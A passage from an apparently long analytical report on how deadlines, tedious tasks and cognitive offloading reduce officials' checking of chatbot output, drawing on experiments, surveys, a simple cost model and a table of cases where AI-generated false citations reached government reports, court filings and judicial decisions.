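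That is a small shift, and some of it may not reflect reliance on the AI. The index ignores direction, so an expert who moves from 40% to 30% when the AI's estimate is 60% scores 0.25 for moving away from the advice. Rushed estimates are probably more erratic, which would raise the index even if reliance stayed the same. The index also combines good and bad advice, and the AI was very accurate on about half of the images. The study therefore suggests that specialists rely somewhat more on an AI when they are in a hurry, but it doesn't show that they accept more of its errors.

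### Going back to the documents

None of these experiments required anyone to look something up. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task much closer to an official's. The 393 participants played city council members. A company had contaminated the city's water and offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read up to seven documents, including a map, a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and a government brochure, and wrote an essay explaining whether to accept the offer.

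Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some had a chatbot throughout, some only for the first third, some only for the last third, and some not at all. The chatbot had all seven documents and linked its answers to them. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of how far to trust a source. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

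| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start did best when given 10 minutes but tended to do worst when given 30. The overall reversal was statistically significant (p < 0.001), though many of the individual gaps were not. With 10 minutes, for instance, people with early access did clearly better than those with late access, but not clearly better than those with no chatbot.

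The 30-minute column matters more for checking. People who had 30 minutes and no chatbot opened an average of 3.63 documents while writing, compared with 2.42 for those who had the chatbot throughout. The chatbot users were also worse at judging which sources deserved trust, getting 34% right compared with 44%. People who had the chatbot early or throughout opened hardly more documents while writing when they had 30 minutes than when they had 10.

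The extra time did not lead to more checking. If staff start from a chatbot's summary and see no reason to go back to the originals, moving a deadline from Tuesday to Friday may produce a document that is more polished but no better checked. When Zhi and colleagues asked participants who had 30 minutes and continuous access to a chatbot how they had worked, the most common answer (37.8%) was that they had used it to confirm facts and clear up doubts, which does not verify facts that the chatbot itself supplied.

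Some evidence suggests that short deadlines change what people want from a chatbot. Among people with continuous access, 26.0% of those given 10 minutes said they had put its text directly into their essays, but with 30 minutes this was no longer among the three most common approaches. Among people who had the chatbot only at the start, however, the share was about the same for both time limits (20.5% and 23.5%). A shortage of time doesn't always increase use, either. When people got the chatbot only for the last third of a 10-minute task, 38.0% made little or no use of it, presumably because they were busy finishing.

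The experiment shows how often people go back to the places where they might discover a false statement. It can't show how many false statements rushed people accept, because the researchers found no errors in the chatbot's answers when they tested it.

### From seconds to days

Puzzles that people have only seconds to solve may be a fair model of the last hour before a deadline. An official with one hour to check 100 claims has 36 seconds for each, about as long as the puzzle solvers had. The experiments suggest that such a rushed official will make less use of good information, will have trouble replacing a bad answer even after spotting it, and may keep whatever the draft already says.

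Experiments with a countdown are a poor model of the days leading up to a deadline. An official with a week left can decide what to do first, ask for an extension, or hand a section to a colleague, but someone solving a timed puzzle can't. Renfer still had a week when he filed. Rosbach and colleagues similarly note about their own study that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a timer on each one.

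A chatbot can also save an official two days of drafting, compared with a few seconds of thought for someone solving a puzzle. Deadlines may therefore increase chatbot use considerably in offices, even though the time limit in Shaw and Nave's experiment slightly reduced it. The evidence is weakest here, because nobody in these experiments had to choose between writing a long document and having a chatbot write it.

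The error rates were unrealistically high. About half of the puzzle chatbot's answers were wrong, and four in ten of the alien doctors' recommendations were wrong or second-best. Officials who use current chatbots will see errors much less often, and people who rarely see errors tend to look for them less carefully. So it is hard to say whether officials would follow a larger or smaller share of wrong answers than the participants did.

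The alien doctors had every rule and symptom in front of them, so they could check a recommendation by reasoning, but an official can't check that way whether page 295 of a decision contains a certain sentence. Somebody has to open the decision, and that takes roughly as long on a busy day as on a quiet one.

A shortage of time therefore reduces checking even if it has no effect at all on trust. Suppose a report has 60 citations, 5% of citations are false, and checking one takes six minutes and reveals a false one 90% of the time. On average the report contains three false citations. Checking them all takes six hours and leaves 0.3. If drafting has overrun and only two hours remain, the official can check 20, which leaves

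3 − 20 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 2.1

false citations on average. The official in this example is no more credulous than before and works at the same speed. Checking tends to come last, so it absorbs the delays of everything before it. The figures are illustrative, and an official who checks the most doubtful citations first will do better than this.

### What a check is worth to the person who does it

Officials who have two hours left must also want to spend them on checking. A deadline changes the cost side of the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile. A check may take six minutes on any day, but six minutes are worth more when the report is due this afternoon. Checking pays the official when

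p · d · L > w · t

Here *p* is again the chance that the claim is false, *d* is the chance that the check reveals it, and *t* is the number of minutes the check takes. *L* is the official's own expected loss if a false claim gets through, in minutes of ordinary working time, allowing for the chance that nobody notices. The value of a minute is *w*, which is 1 on an ordinary day. If *w* is 4, the official would give up four minutes next week for one more minute now.

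Take some illustrative figures: *p* = 0.05, *d* = 0.9, *L* = 500 and *t* = 6. The expected benefit of a check is

0.05 × 0.9 × 500 = 22.5 minutes

On an ordinary day the check takes 6 minutes and is easily worthwhile. When *w* is 4, those 6 minutes are worth 24 ordinary ones, so the check is no longer worthwhile, even though the official has not become careless or more trusting. With these figures, checking stops being worthwhile once a minute is worth more than 3.75 ordinary ones.

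That margin is narrow, so small changes can reverse the result. Even with *w* at 4, a citation with a 10% chance of being false is worth checking, since the benefit is then 45 minutes. So is any citation that takes five minutes to check instead of six. A deadline is therefore a reason to check selectively and quickly, but seldom a reason to check nothing.

Two complications make things worse. A rushed check may miss more. If *d* falls to 0.6, the benefit is only 15 minutes and checking stops paying once *w* exceeds 2.5. And finding an error creates work. If it takes *r* minutes to repair the passage, the cost of checking becomes

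w · (t + p · d · r)

With *r* at 30 and *w* at 4, this is 29.4 minutes instead of 24. Some people may also prefer not to look for invented cases, because finding one an hour before filing gives an official an immediate problem that might otherwise come later.

The share of the loss that falls on the official makes a bigger difference than any of this. Suppose a false claim still does 500 minutes' worth of damage, but the official bears only a tenth of it and applicants, colleagues or the public bear the rest. Checking now saves the official 2.25 minutes on average, which is less than 6, so for the official the check isn't worth making even on an ordinary day.

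Study 3 of Shaw and Nave gives some support to the idea that people check more when they have something to lose. They recruited 450 people online and randomly assigned 238 of them to get immediate feedback on each answer, plus 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct one. The others got no bonus and no feedback. When the chatbot was wrong, people with the bonus and feedback overrode it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed it slightly more often when it was right (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

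This effect on the acceptance of wrong answers is larger than that of the 30-second limit in Study 2. In terms of the model, the money increased *L*, and the feedback gave people a better idea of *p*. The experiment can't separate the two, since people got both or neither. Most of the effect may have come from the feedback, and officials rarely get anything like it.

Even with the bonus and feedback, participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers more than half the time. They solved 64.2% of the puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was available and wrong, a drop of about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for people with no bonus. The incentives made people better at the puzzles generally but did not reduce the harm from wrong answers.

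Shaw and Nave tested the incentives and the time limit in separate experiments, so it is unknown whether a bonus would still help someone with only 30 seconds. Under the cost model, it should help up to a point, because a higher *L* can offset a higher *w*. Also under the model, more time alone won't be enough for the official who bears a tenth of the loss. With the figures above, that official would check only if a minute were worth less than 0.375 of an ordinary one, which would require having very little other work.

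## Unwanted and complicated tasks

Checking information can be dull or difficult as well as slow. Many officials would rather do something else than look up sixty citations, even on a quiet day. Working out whether an old court ruling covers a new situation may be more interesting, but someone without legal training can spend all afternoon on it and still get it wrong.

An unwanted task lowers the motive to check, and a complicated one lowers the ability. In the terms of the earlier cost model, dislike makes each minute of checking more expensive, while complication makes it less likely that those minutes will reveal the error. The two can occur separately or together:

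| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| The official is willing | A routine form | An unfamiliar legal question |
| The official is unwilling | A reference list | A mandatory justification for a decision already taken |

An official who fills in the same form every week knows roughly what belongs in each box and will probably notice a wrong figure. Checking a reference list takes hardly any more knowledge, since anyone can look up whether a study exists, so any false entries that remain are mostly there because nobody checked them.

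A new housing officer might ask a chatbot whether an old tenancy protects the tenant's daughter. She may read the answer carefully and still not notice that it describes a rule parliament has repealed.

The worst case is a justification that officials are required to write. Suppose a council has decided to close a swimming pool and must publish an assessment of the effect on disabled residents. The officer who writes it doesn't expect it to change the decision, so he has little reason to look for errors. He also might not recognise one, because judging the evidence takes some knowledge of statistics and equality law.

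Money and feedback, which helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment, should help more with the reference list than with the tenancy question, where the officer needs a lawyer. How complicated a task is also depends on the person, since a housing lawyer might find the tenancy question easy. Renfer's brief was closer to the reference list, since he only had to open three opinions.

### The avoidance of mental effort

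Psychologists long assumed that people avoid mental effort much as they avoid physical effort. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) knew of no direct test of this, so they ran six experiments, reported in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*.

In the first experiment, 43 people chose between two decks of cards on a screen, up to 500 times. Each card showed a number. If the number was blue, they said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other, so anyone who chose the second deck kept having to switch rules. The researchers did not mention the difference. People chose the easier deck 68% of the time on average, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other.

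The researchers had told participants that the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they had no reason to think the easier deck would get them out sooner. Avoiding mistakes doesn't fully explain their choices either, because fourteen people made mistakes at a higher rate on the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said they had never noticed the difference between the decks, even after the researchers explained it, and they chose the easier one 71% of the time. An official could similarly drift into a less demanding way of working without ever deciding to skip the checks.

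Checking a draft also involves a lot of switching. The official leaves the text, opens a database, finds the page, reads it and returns to the sentence. But the experiment used a number-sorting task that has no consequences for anybody, so it can't show how much checking people would skip when an applicant's income depends on it.

More intelligent people do not seem to avoid mental effort any less. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people did a similar task and chose the easier option 65% of the time. People with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more (r = 0.21, about 4% of the variation). The dislike of effort can be strong enough that people accept pain to avoid it. In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, people chose a painful stimulus over a memory task more often as the task became harder.

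People do make an effort when it is worthwhile. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* reports that people choosing a film made little effort when all the options were attractive, and more when a good choice made a bigger difference. The paper treats this as a sensible way of weighing effort against benefit rather than as laziness. The officer with the swimming pool assessment may be making a similar calculation. If he thinks no one will read it, a careful version is worth little more to him than a careless one.

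### Deadlines that people make for themselves

People also tend to put off tasks they dislike, which can turn a generous deadline into a tight one. Suppose the officer has ten working days for the assessment, which takes three days to write and one to check. If he starts on the eighth morning, he has time to write it but not to check it. Extending the deadline by a week wouldn't help if he also started a week later.

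The timed experiments with chatbots did not test procrastination, because the researchers set the time limits and everyone started at once. A chatbot could make procrastination worse, because an official who knows that a draft takes ten minutes can leave it until the last afternoon and still meet the deadline. But having a draft to work from might also make an unpleasant task easier to start.

### Handing the effort to a tool

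*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, a broader meaning than in the earlier contrast with cognitive surrender. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) adds that people offload when the benefit seems worth the effort of using the aid, and that their confidence in their own ability also affects whether they do. It describes research on offloading to AI assistants as largely theoretical or correlational.

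In an experiment for *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 498 people each did four tasks, such as finding information or writing something, and could ask GPT-4o for help. A hidden timer recorded how long they took, and they rated their mental effort afterwards. People underestimated how often they would use AI and overestimated how much it helped with simple tasks. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that AI assistance always reduced effort but did not always save time, and that tasks felt shorter because they were less work.

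Officials may therefore use a chatbot to save effort even when it saves no time, and a longer deadline would not remove that reason.

Offloading a task can also make the work harder to check later. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had let the AI write the code. A study of 21 developers found no major difference in understanding, but a study that small could easily have missed one. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites large field studies in which AI tended to improve students' work while they had it, but they did worse in closed-book exams without it.

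*Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* reports older experiments in which people stored information outside their heads and researchers secretly added to it. The participants rarely noticed, and they often later remembered the additions as genuine. An official who pastes a chatbot's findings into a notes file and returns to it a month later could make the same mistake, though these experiments did not use a language model.

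Experiments with language models thus support two of the steps: chatbots reduce effort, and people who delegate a task can end up understanding it less well. None of these experiments tested whether people let more false statements through when they dislike a task. The best evidence for that step is what workers report about themselves.

### What 319 workers reported

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 real tasks and said they had thought critically about 555 of them (59%).

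For each task, participants also rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. More confidence in the AI went with less critical thinking. The coefficient was −0.69 per point, and since

e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.50

each extra point roughly halved the odds that someone reported thinking critically, other things being equal. Someone with a 60% chance of doing so would fall to about 43%. Confidence in one's own ability to do the task went the other way and raised the odds by about 30% per point. Confidence in one's ability to evaluate the output raised them by about 36%, though this result was only just statistically significant. Trust in AI in general made no difference once confidence in it for the particular task was taken into account.

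Participants also explained in their own words what got in the way:

| Barrier | People who named it |
|---|---|
| Trusting or relying on the AI | 83 |
| Not knowing how to improve the answer | 72 |
| Difficulty inspecting the answer | 58 |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| Lack of time | 44 |
| The output was secondary to their goal | 14 |
| Checking was not their job | 11 |

A participant in sales had a daily quota and said he didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". Another wrote marketing pages and left verification to "another part of the team". A third gave summarizing meeting minutes as an example of a trivial task. But a public body's minutes may be the only record of why it made a decision.

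Lack of time comes fairly low on the list, but the numbers don't show which causes matter most. Lee and colleagues asked people who had thought critically what obstacles they met, and asked the others why they hadn't, so the list partly combines answers to different questions. People may also be unaware of their own reasons, as some of Kool's card players apparently were.

All of this is self-reported. "Critical thinking" covered much more than verification and could include rewriting a prompt or adjusting the tone of an email, so the 59% is not a rate of fact-checking. When describing what they did, 114 people mentioned comparing the output with outside sources and only 23 mentioned checking the sources it cited. More people may have done these things without saying so.

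The survey can't show causation either, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Confidence in the AI might make people careless, but people may also be confident because they have checked similar answers before and found them right. The sample was also young, with 72% under 35, and was recruited through an online research platform rather than from government offices.

Still, 116 people in the survey said they thought critically to avoid a bad outcome, which was the most common reason given. A pharmacist, for example, double-checked a document about her professional training because an error could get her suspended.

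### The expertise problem

An official who asks a chatbot about tenancy law usually doesn't know much about it, so a wrong answer is hard for them to spot. One of Lee's participants said that when you don't know the topic, "it's hard to determine whether the AI is giving the correct answer". Others doubted their own ability, for example to write a legal letter, and accepted the output by default.

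The Icelandic trial of answers about the European Union shows what a specialist can add. Einarsson and colleagues found that among the web-search answers, an answer's fluency and relevance gave no indication of whether its sources were sound, so judging them took someone who knew the sources. The researchers also noticed that none of the 287 web-search answers cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. A reader from elsewhere would be unlikely to notice the omission.

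Some errors are easier to detect than others. A reader without legal training can compare a quotation with the page it supposedly came from, but it takes a lawyer to see that a correctly quoted case concerns a different kind of claim, or that the answer leaves out the leading decision.

Experts are able to check a model's answers but may not want to. In the research on cockpits and control rooms, experts grew complacent too, and Renfer knew how to read an appeals court opinion. Lee's results are more encouraging, because people who felt able to do a task themselves reported thinking more critically. But those people weren't necessarily experts, and the results don't show whether they caught more errors. A manager who gives the complicated questions to specialists may still find that they don't open the sources when the work bores them.

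### Too many cases

The political scientist Michael Lipsky described public work of this kind in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public and have considerable discretion. They have more cases than they can handle properly, so they develop routines and shortcuts to cope. For example, they might sort people into rough categories or favour the cases most likely to go well. Lipsky argued that these habits become, in effect, the policy that the public receives.

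A caseworker with forty files can read a chatbot's summaries and open only the files that look alarming. This is a reasonable way to ration attention if the summaries are reliable, but an omission can make an alarming file look ordinary. Lipsky's theory predicts that staff will take such shortcuts, but not how often a language model will mislead them.

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested a model on files of this kind. They worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that suspected it was staying involved with some families for too long. Each family usually had a service plan listing activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The researchers gave the caseworkers' notes from 100 cases to Llama 3.1, a small model they could run without sending data outside. The model summarised each note, then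 answered yes or no to whether the note indicated work or progress on an activity. One researcher labelled all 6,031 notes by hand, consulting colleagues at the agency about unclear ones.

| Length of case | Agreement with the human labels | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes that the model marked as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% |
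| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% |

Cohen's kappa is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The model did clearly better on the short cases than on the long ones, which more often involved courts, children living away from home and new problems that the plan did not cover. In cases lasting 233 to 387 days, it labelled nearly half of the notes that contained no relevant work or progress as containing some. A supervisor who relied on those labels could think that a family was working through its plan when the caseworker was dealing with a new crisis.

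Some of the errors occurred because the researchers had removed names to protect the families, so the model often couldn't identify which parent a note was about. Llama 3.1 is also old and small by the standards of autumn 2026, and a stronger model would probably do better. But agencies with sensitive files have a good reason to prefer models they can run themselves.

Other difficulties would remain with any model. In one case the plan called for the agency to involve the parents with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. Even the agency's staff had to use judgment to decide whether that counted as work on the activity. Practitioners most wanted support with cases that required trained judgment, and the model was weakest on those cases. Moon and colleagues concluded that such models could help caseworkers find themes and gaps in long files but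 should not decide what counts as progress.

The study tested the model, not the caseworkers, so it provides no evidence of how often they would have accepted its errors. The longest cases averaged about 124 notes of 241 words each, so someone who doubted a summary of such a file would have roughly 30,000 words to read about one family.

### How many officials use chatbots, and which ones

Many officials now use these tools, though the surveys measure different things. In a survey of 3,335 people in ten countries, the market research company Public First found that 74% of public servants use AI. Only 18% thought their governments used it effectively, according to ITIF (2026), an American think tank whose Center for Data Innovation commissioned the index with sponsorship from Google. In the United States, Gallup polling reported by Semafor found that 43% of public-sector employees said they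 used AI at work at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 28% in mid-2024, but only 21% used it frequently.

In the British government's 2025 staff survey, which had 343,961 respondents, 27% said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*. The share was 57% in the science and technology department and 50% in the Treasury. An official who used a chatbot daily but saved half an hour a week would not count, so these figures do not measure how many officials use AI.

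Unapproved use is harder to measure because people have a reason to hide it. In Canada, KPMG (2025) found that half of the public servants who used AI in their jobs relied on publicly available tools, while only 22% of public-sector organisations had adopted AI. Employers may allow some public tools, but many of these employees were probably working without much guidance. *GenAI in the shadows* (Boucher, Tangi and colleagues), which draws on a survey of public managers in seven EU countries, describes employees adopting generative AI in a "shadow" manner that can bypass the organisation. Among British workers in general, almost one in ten had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

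Thomson Reuters attributes shadow use in government mainly to slow procurement and approval, while free tools are available immediately. Shadow use makes checking harder. A manager who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote the reference list has no special reason to look up the references, and the official who used the chatbot can't easily ask a colleague to check the list without admitting where it came from.

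### Whether handing over dull work frees time for judgment

Governments that promote these tools argue that removing tedious work improves officials' judgment. Digital.govt.nz, the New Zealand government's site on digital services, says that streamlining routine tasks reduces errors and lets employees "focus on more meaningful work". This is plausible, because a caseworker who no longer types up notes until six could spend the time rereading a difficult file, and a less tired official may well check more carefully.

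Delegating a tedious task to a chatbot works best when the chatbot only rearranges what the official already has. If an official gives it twenty real references to reformat, it does the tedious work and the official can compare the two lists in a few minutes. An official who asks it to find twenty references has to look up every one.

That second kind of help replaces one dull task with another. Lee's participants reported that their effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. When writing a report, many people find composing an argument more interesting than looking up someone else's citations. An office could therefore give a language model the work its staff liked and leave them with the checking, which they are more likely to skip. Lee and colleagues also cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who warned in 1983 that automating routine work deprives people of the practice they need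 when something unusual happens.

The British evidence doesn't establish what officials do with the time they save. Officials who answered the staff survey estimated how much time they had saved, but weren't asked how they spent it. Their estimates may also be too high, if less effort makes a task feel shorter. Head Topics reports that when the business and trade department trialled Redbox, a government AI tool, some tasks, such as producing research, took less time, while others, such as analysing data, took longer. Those results concern the speed of the work and don't show that anyone used the time saved to check a source.

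An hour saved each week would be enough to check ten citations at six minutes each. But in Lipsky's account, demand for public services tends to grow with the capacity to meet it, so staff may not get to keep that hour. If a caseworker finishes early and the manager assigns two more families, the hour goes to the new cases, and the caseworker has more summaries to check.

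## False material found in government documents

Overworked officials with unreliable tools will probably publish false material sometimes, and by late 2026 people had found it in documents from several governments. Staff at public bodies wrote some of these documents, and consultants wrote others. Some were court filings, decisions or police evidence, where a false statement can directly affect a person's case.

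In the table, "admitted" means that the body or firm responsible acknowledged using AI, and "inferred" means that someone else concluded from the errors that AI had been used.

| Document | What was false | Who raised it | AI use | Known deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy (2026) | At least 6 of 67 sources | A civil rights group, then journalists | Admitted | None | Withdrawn; two officials suspended |
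| South Africa's white paper on immigration (2026) | Over 100 references | Journalists | Accepted as apparent | None | Two officials suspended; policy kept |
| EU cybersecurity agency's threat reports (2025) | 26 of 492 footnotes in one report | University researchers | Admitted | None | Errors acknowledged |
| US report on children's health (2025) | Studies, authors and journals | Journalists | Inferred | 100 days | Corrected within hours |
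| Deloitte's report for Australia (2025) | References and a quotation | An academic | Admitted | None | Corrected; partial refund |
| Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador (2025) | References | Journalists | Admitted | None | Corrected |
| UK prosecutors' extradition filing (2025) | 2 court cases | Their own junior counsel, then the other side | Accepted as likely | None | Apology; 78 other cases reviewed |
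| UK prosecutors' argument in a youth case (2026) | 1 court case | Not reported | Probable | None | Internal review |
| West Midlands Police report (2025) | A football match | MPs questioned it | Denied, then admitted | Date of the next match | Chief constable retired |
| Opinion by US judge Julien Neals (2025) | Quotations and case outcomes | Lawyers in the case | Admitted | None | Withdrawn |
| Order by US judge Henry Wingate (2025) | Parties and quotations | Lawyers for the state | Admitted | None | Replaced |
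| Indian tax assessment (2025) | 3 court rulings | The taxpayer | Inferred | Statutory limit | Set aside |
| US notices for teen pregnancy grants (2026) | Up to 5 of 7 articles | A lawyer for the plaintiffs | Not established | None | Policy blocked, mostly on other grounds |

### Drafts by government staff

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Article One, a civil rights group, wrote a letter identifying six of the draft's sources as fictitious. *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* describes how the letter prompted an investigation by the news site News24. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April.

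Accounts differ on what was invented. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) quotes News24's finding that several of the journals were "completely fictitious". But TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) describes false articles credited to real journals and to authors who had never written on those topics. A reader is more likely to miss the second kind, because the journal and the author turn up in a search.

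Malatsi at first said only that AI was the most plausible explanation. The department's director-general then blamed "irresponsible use of AI tools" (Moyo, 2026, *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*). Malatsi later told Parliament that staff had not disclosed their use of AI, and that the department had learned of the false references only from the press (*Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*). He had already admitted that his department had failed to spot the false references before publication (Semafor, 2026, *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources*). The Cabinet didn't catch them either. Ministers probably read such a draft for its policies and assume that the department has checked its sources.

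Looking up all 67 sources would have taken less than seven hours at six minutes each. After the withdrawal, Malatsi hoped to have a final policy by the end of the financial year in March 2027. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that by September 2026 Malatsi was promising only a new draft by then.

The same spring, News24 found more than 100 fabricated references in a white paper from South Africa's Department of Home Affairs. They were all in a separate list at the end, and the text never cited them. The department suspended two officials but kept the policy, arguing that the list did not materially affect it. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it also means the references can't have informed the white paper, so somebody probably added the list to make a finished document look researched.

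ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that AI had introduced false sources into two threat reports it published in 2025. Researchers at Germany's Westfälische Hochschule told *Der Spiegel* that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong. That is about 5%, so a reviewer who checked ten footnotes at random would more likely than not have found no errors.

The US report on children's health is the only case in the table where an order set a fixed period for writing the document. On 13 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created the Make America Healthy Again Commission and gave it 100 days to submit an assessment of chronic disease in children. The assessment was therefore due on 24 May, and the White House published it on 22 May.

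A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies cited in the government's report did not appear to exist. One listed Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, as an author, but she said she had not written it. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", though bad formatting can't explain a citation to a study that nobody wrote. The government published a corrected version within hours.

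*The Washington Post* also found that some of the report's web addresses contained a string of letters that ChatGPT adds to its citations. This is better evidence of AI use than a missing study, since people can invent or misremember studies too. But it only suggests that somebody used ChatGPT to find those references, not that ChatGPT wrote the report.

The commission worked for almost all of the 100 days it had, which fits the premise about deadlines. But it is not publicly known who compiled the references or whether they were short of time.

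### Reports by consultants

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious because the report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge knew the sources well enough to notice the errors, as did the retired staff judge advocate who caught Renfer's.

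Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had caused errors in the footnotes and reference list, published a corrected version and repaid part of its fee. Some accounts put the refund at $290,000 out of $440,000. That looks like a mistake, because the whole contract cost 440,000 Australian dollars, which was about 290,000 US dollars.

Deloitte also wrote a 526-page health care report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. *The Independent*, a local news site, reported in November 2025 that the report contained fake citations. Deloitte corrected the citations and reissued the report.

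Little public evidence shows what either government checked before accepting its report. Officials evidently didn't look up every reference, or they would have found some missing. Departments hire consultants partly so that their own staff don't have to do the research, and an official reviewing the result is likely to ask whether it answers the question and stays within the contract. The consultants may expect the client to raise any problems. One worker in Lee, Sarkar and colleagues' survey similarly left verification to another part of the team.

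The refund shows that a false reference can cost a contractor money. The Canadian government now requires bidders to disclose how they plan to use AI.

### Court filings and police evidence

The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, cited two nonexistent cases in a document opposing two people's appeals against extradition to Romania. It filed the document on 3 June 2025, according to the AI Incident Database. Junior counsel then repeated the citations in a second document.

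Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited two hallucinated cases. The court did not notice they were false when it considered whether to give permission to appeal. Junior counsel questioned the citations internally shortly before the appellants raised them. By February 2026 the CPS had dropped both cases from its argument without explaining why to the court.

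The CPS said that the citations probably came from AI, but that the "operative cause" was a lawyer's failure to check them, according to Rowe's *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*. The judge, Mr Justice Sweeting, reported the CPS's explanation in his ruling. He accepted the apology and noted that the errors had not affected the appeals.

The CPS also reviewed 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer and found no concerns. If those cases were typical and the reviewers looked up every authority, the lawyer's true rate is probably below 4% of cases, since

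(1 − 0.038)^78 ≈ 0.05

If the rate were higher, the chance of finding no errors in 78 cases would have been less than 5%. This suggests that the errors are occasional rather than habitual. The repetition in the second document is more worrying, because a citation that a colleague has already filed looks as if someone has checked it.

In October 2026 a senior Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutor admitted that another ruling she had discussed in detail before the High Court did not exist. She said she had meant a real decision from 15 years earlier. Two judges called this explanation unsatisfactory. According to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited non-existent precedent in High Court*, relaying a report by the *Guardian*, the citation probably came from an AI summary shown during an internet search. Officials can therefore copy false text from a language model without deciding to use a chatbot.

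In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police prepared a report on whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, explaining that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. He retired later that month.

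The match at Aston Villa had a fixed date, so the force had a deadline of sorts, but that doesn't show that the officers lacked time to look up a football result. The Chief Inspector of Constabulary, Andy Cooke, found that the force had shown confirmation bias in gathering its evidence, favouring information that supported a view it already held. This resembles the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found among members of the public.

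The police can also misuse AI without introducing a false statement. In a case from September 2026, an officer gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a personal statement that "meets the higher harm category for sentencing". Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, note that the statement drew on what the victim had said. It may therefore have contained no hallucination, but its emphasis came from the officer and the chatbot, when the document is supposed to give the victim's own account.

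The appeal judges said police officers should never prepare a witness statement in this way, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). By late October, forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements (Thorne, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, 2026).

### Decisions

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew or replaced decisions that contained false material. An opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey in a shareholder lawsuit misstated the outcomes of cases and included invented quotations. An order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi against a state law on diversity programmes named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that the law did not contain.

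Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges for an explanation and published their letters that October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both said the draft had gone onto the public docket before the usual review. Wingate's was a temporary restraining order, which courts are meant to issue quickly, but he blamed the missing review rather than a shortage of time.

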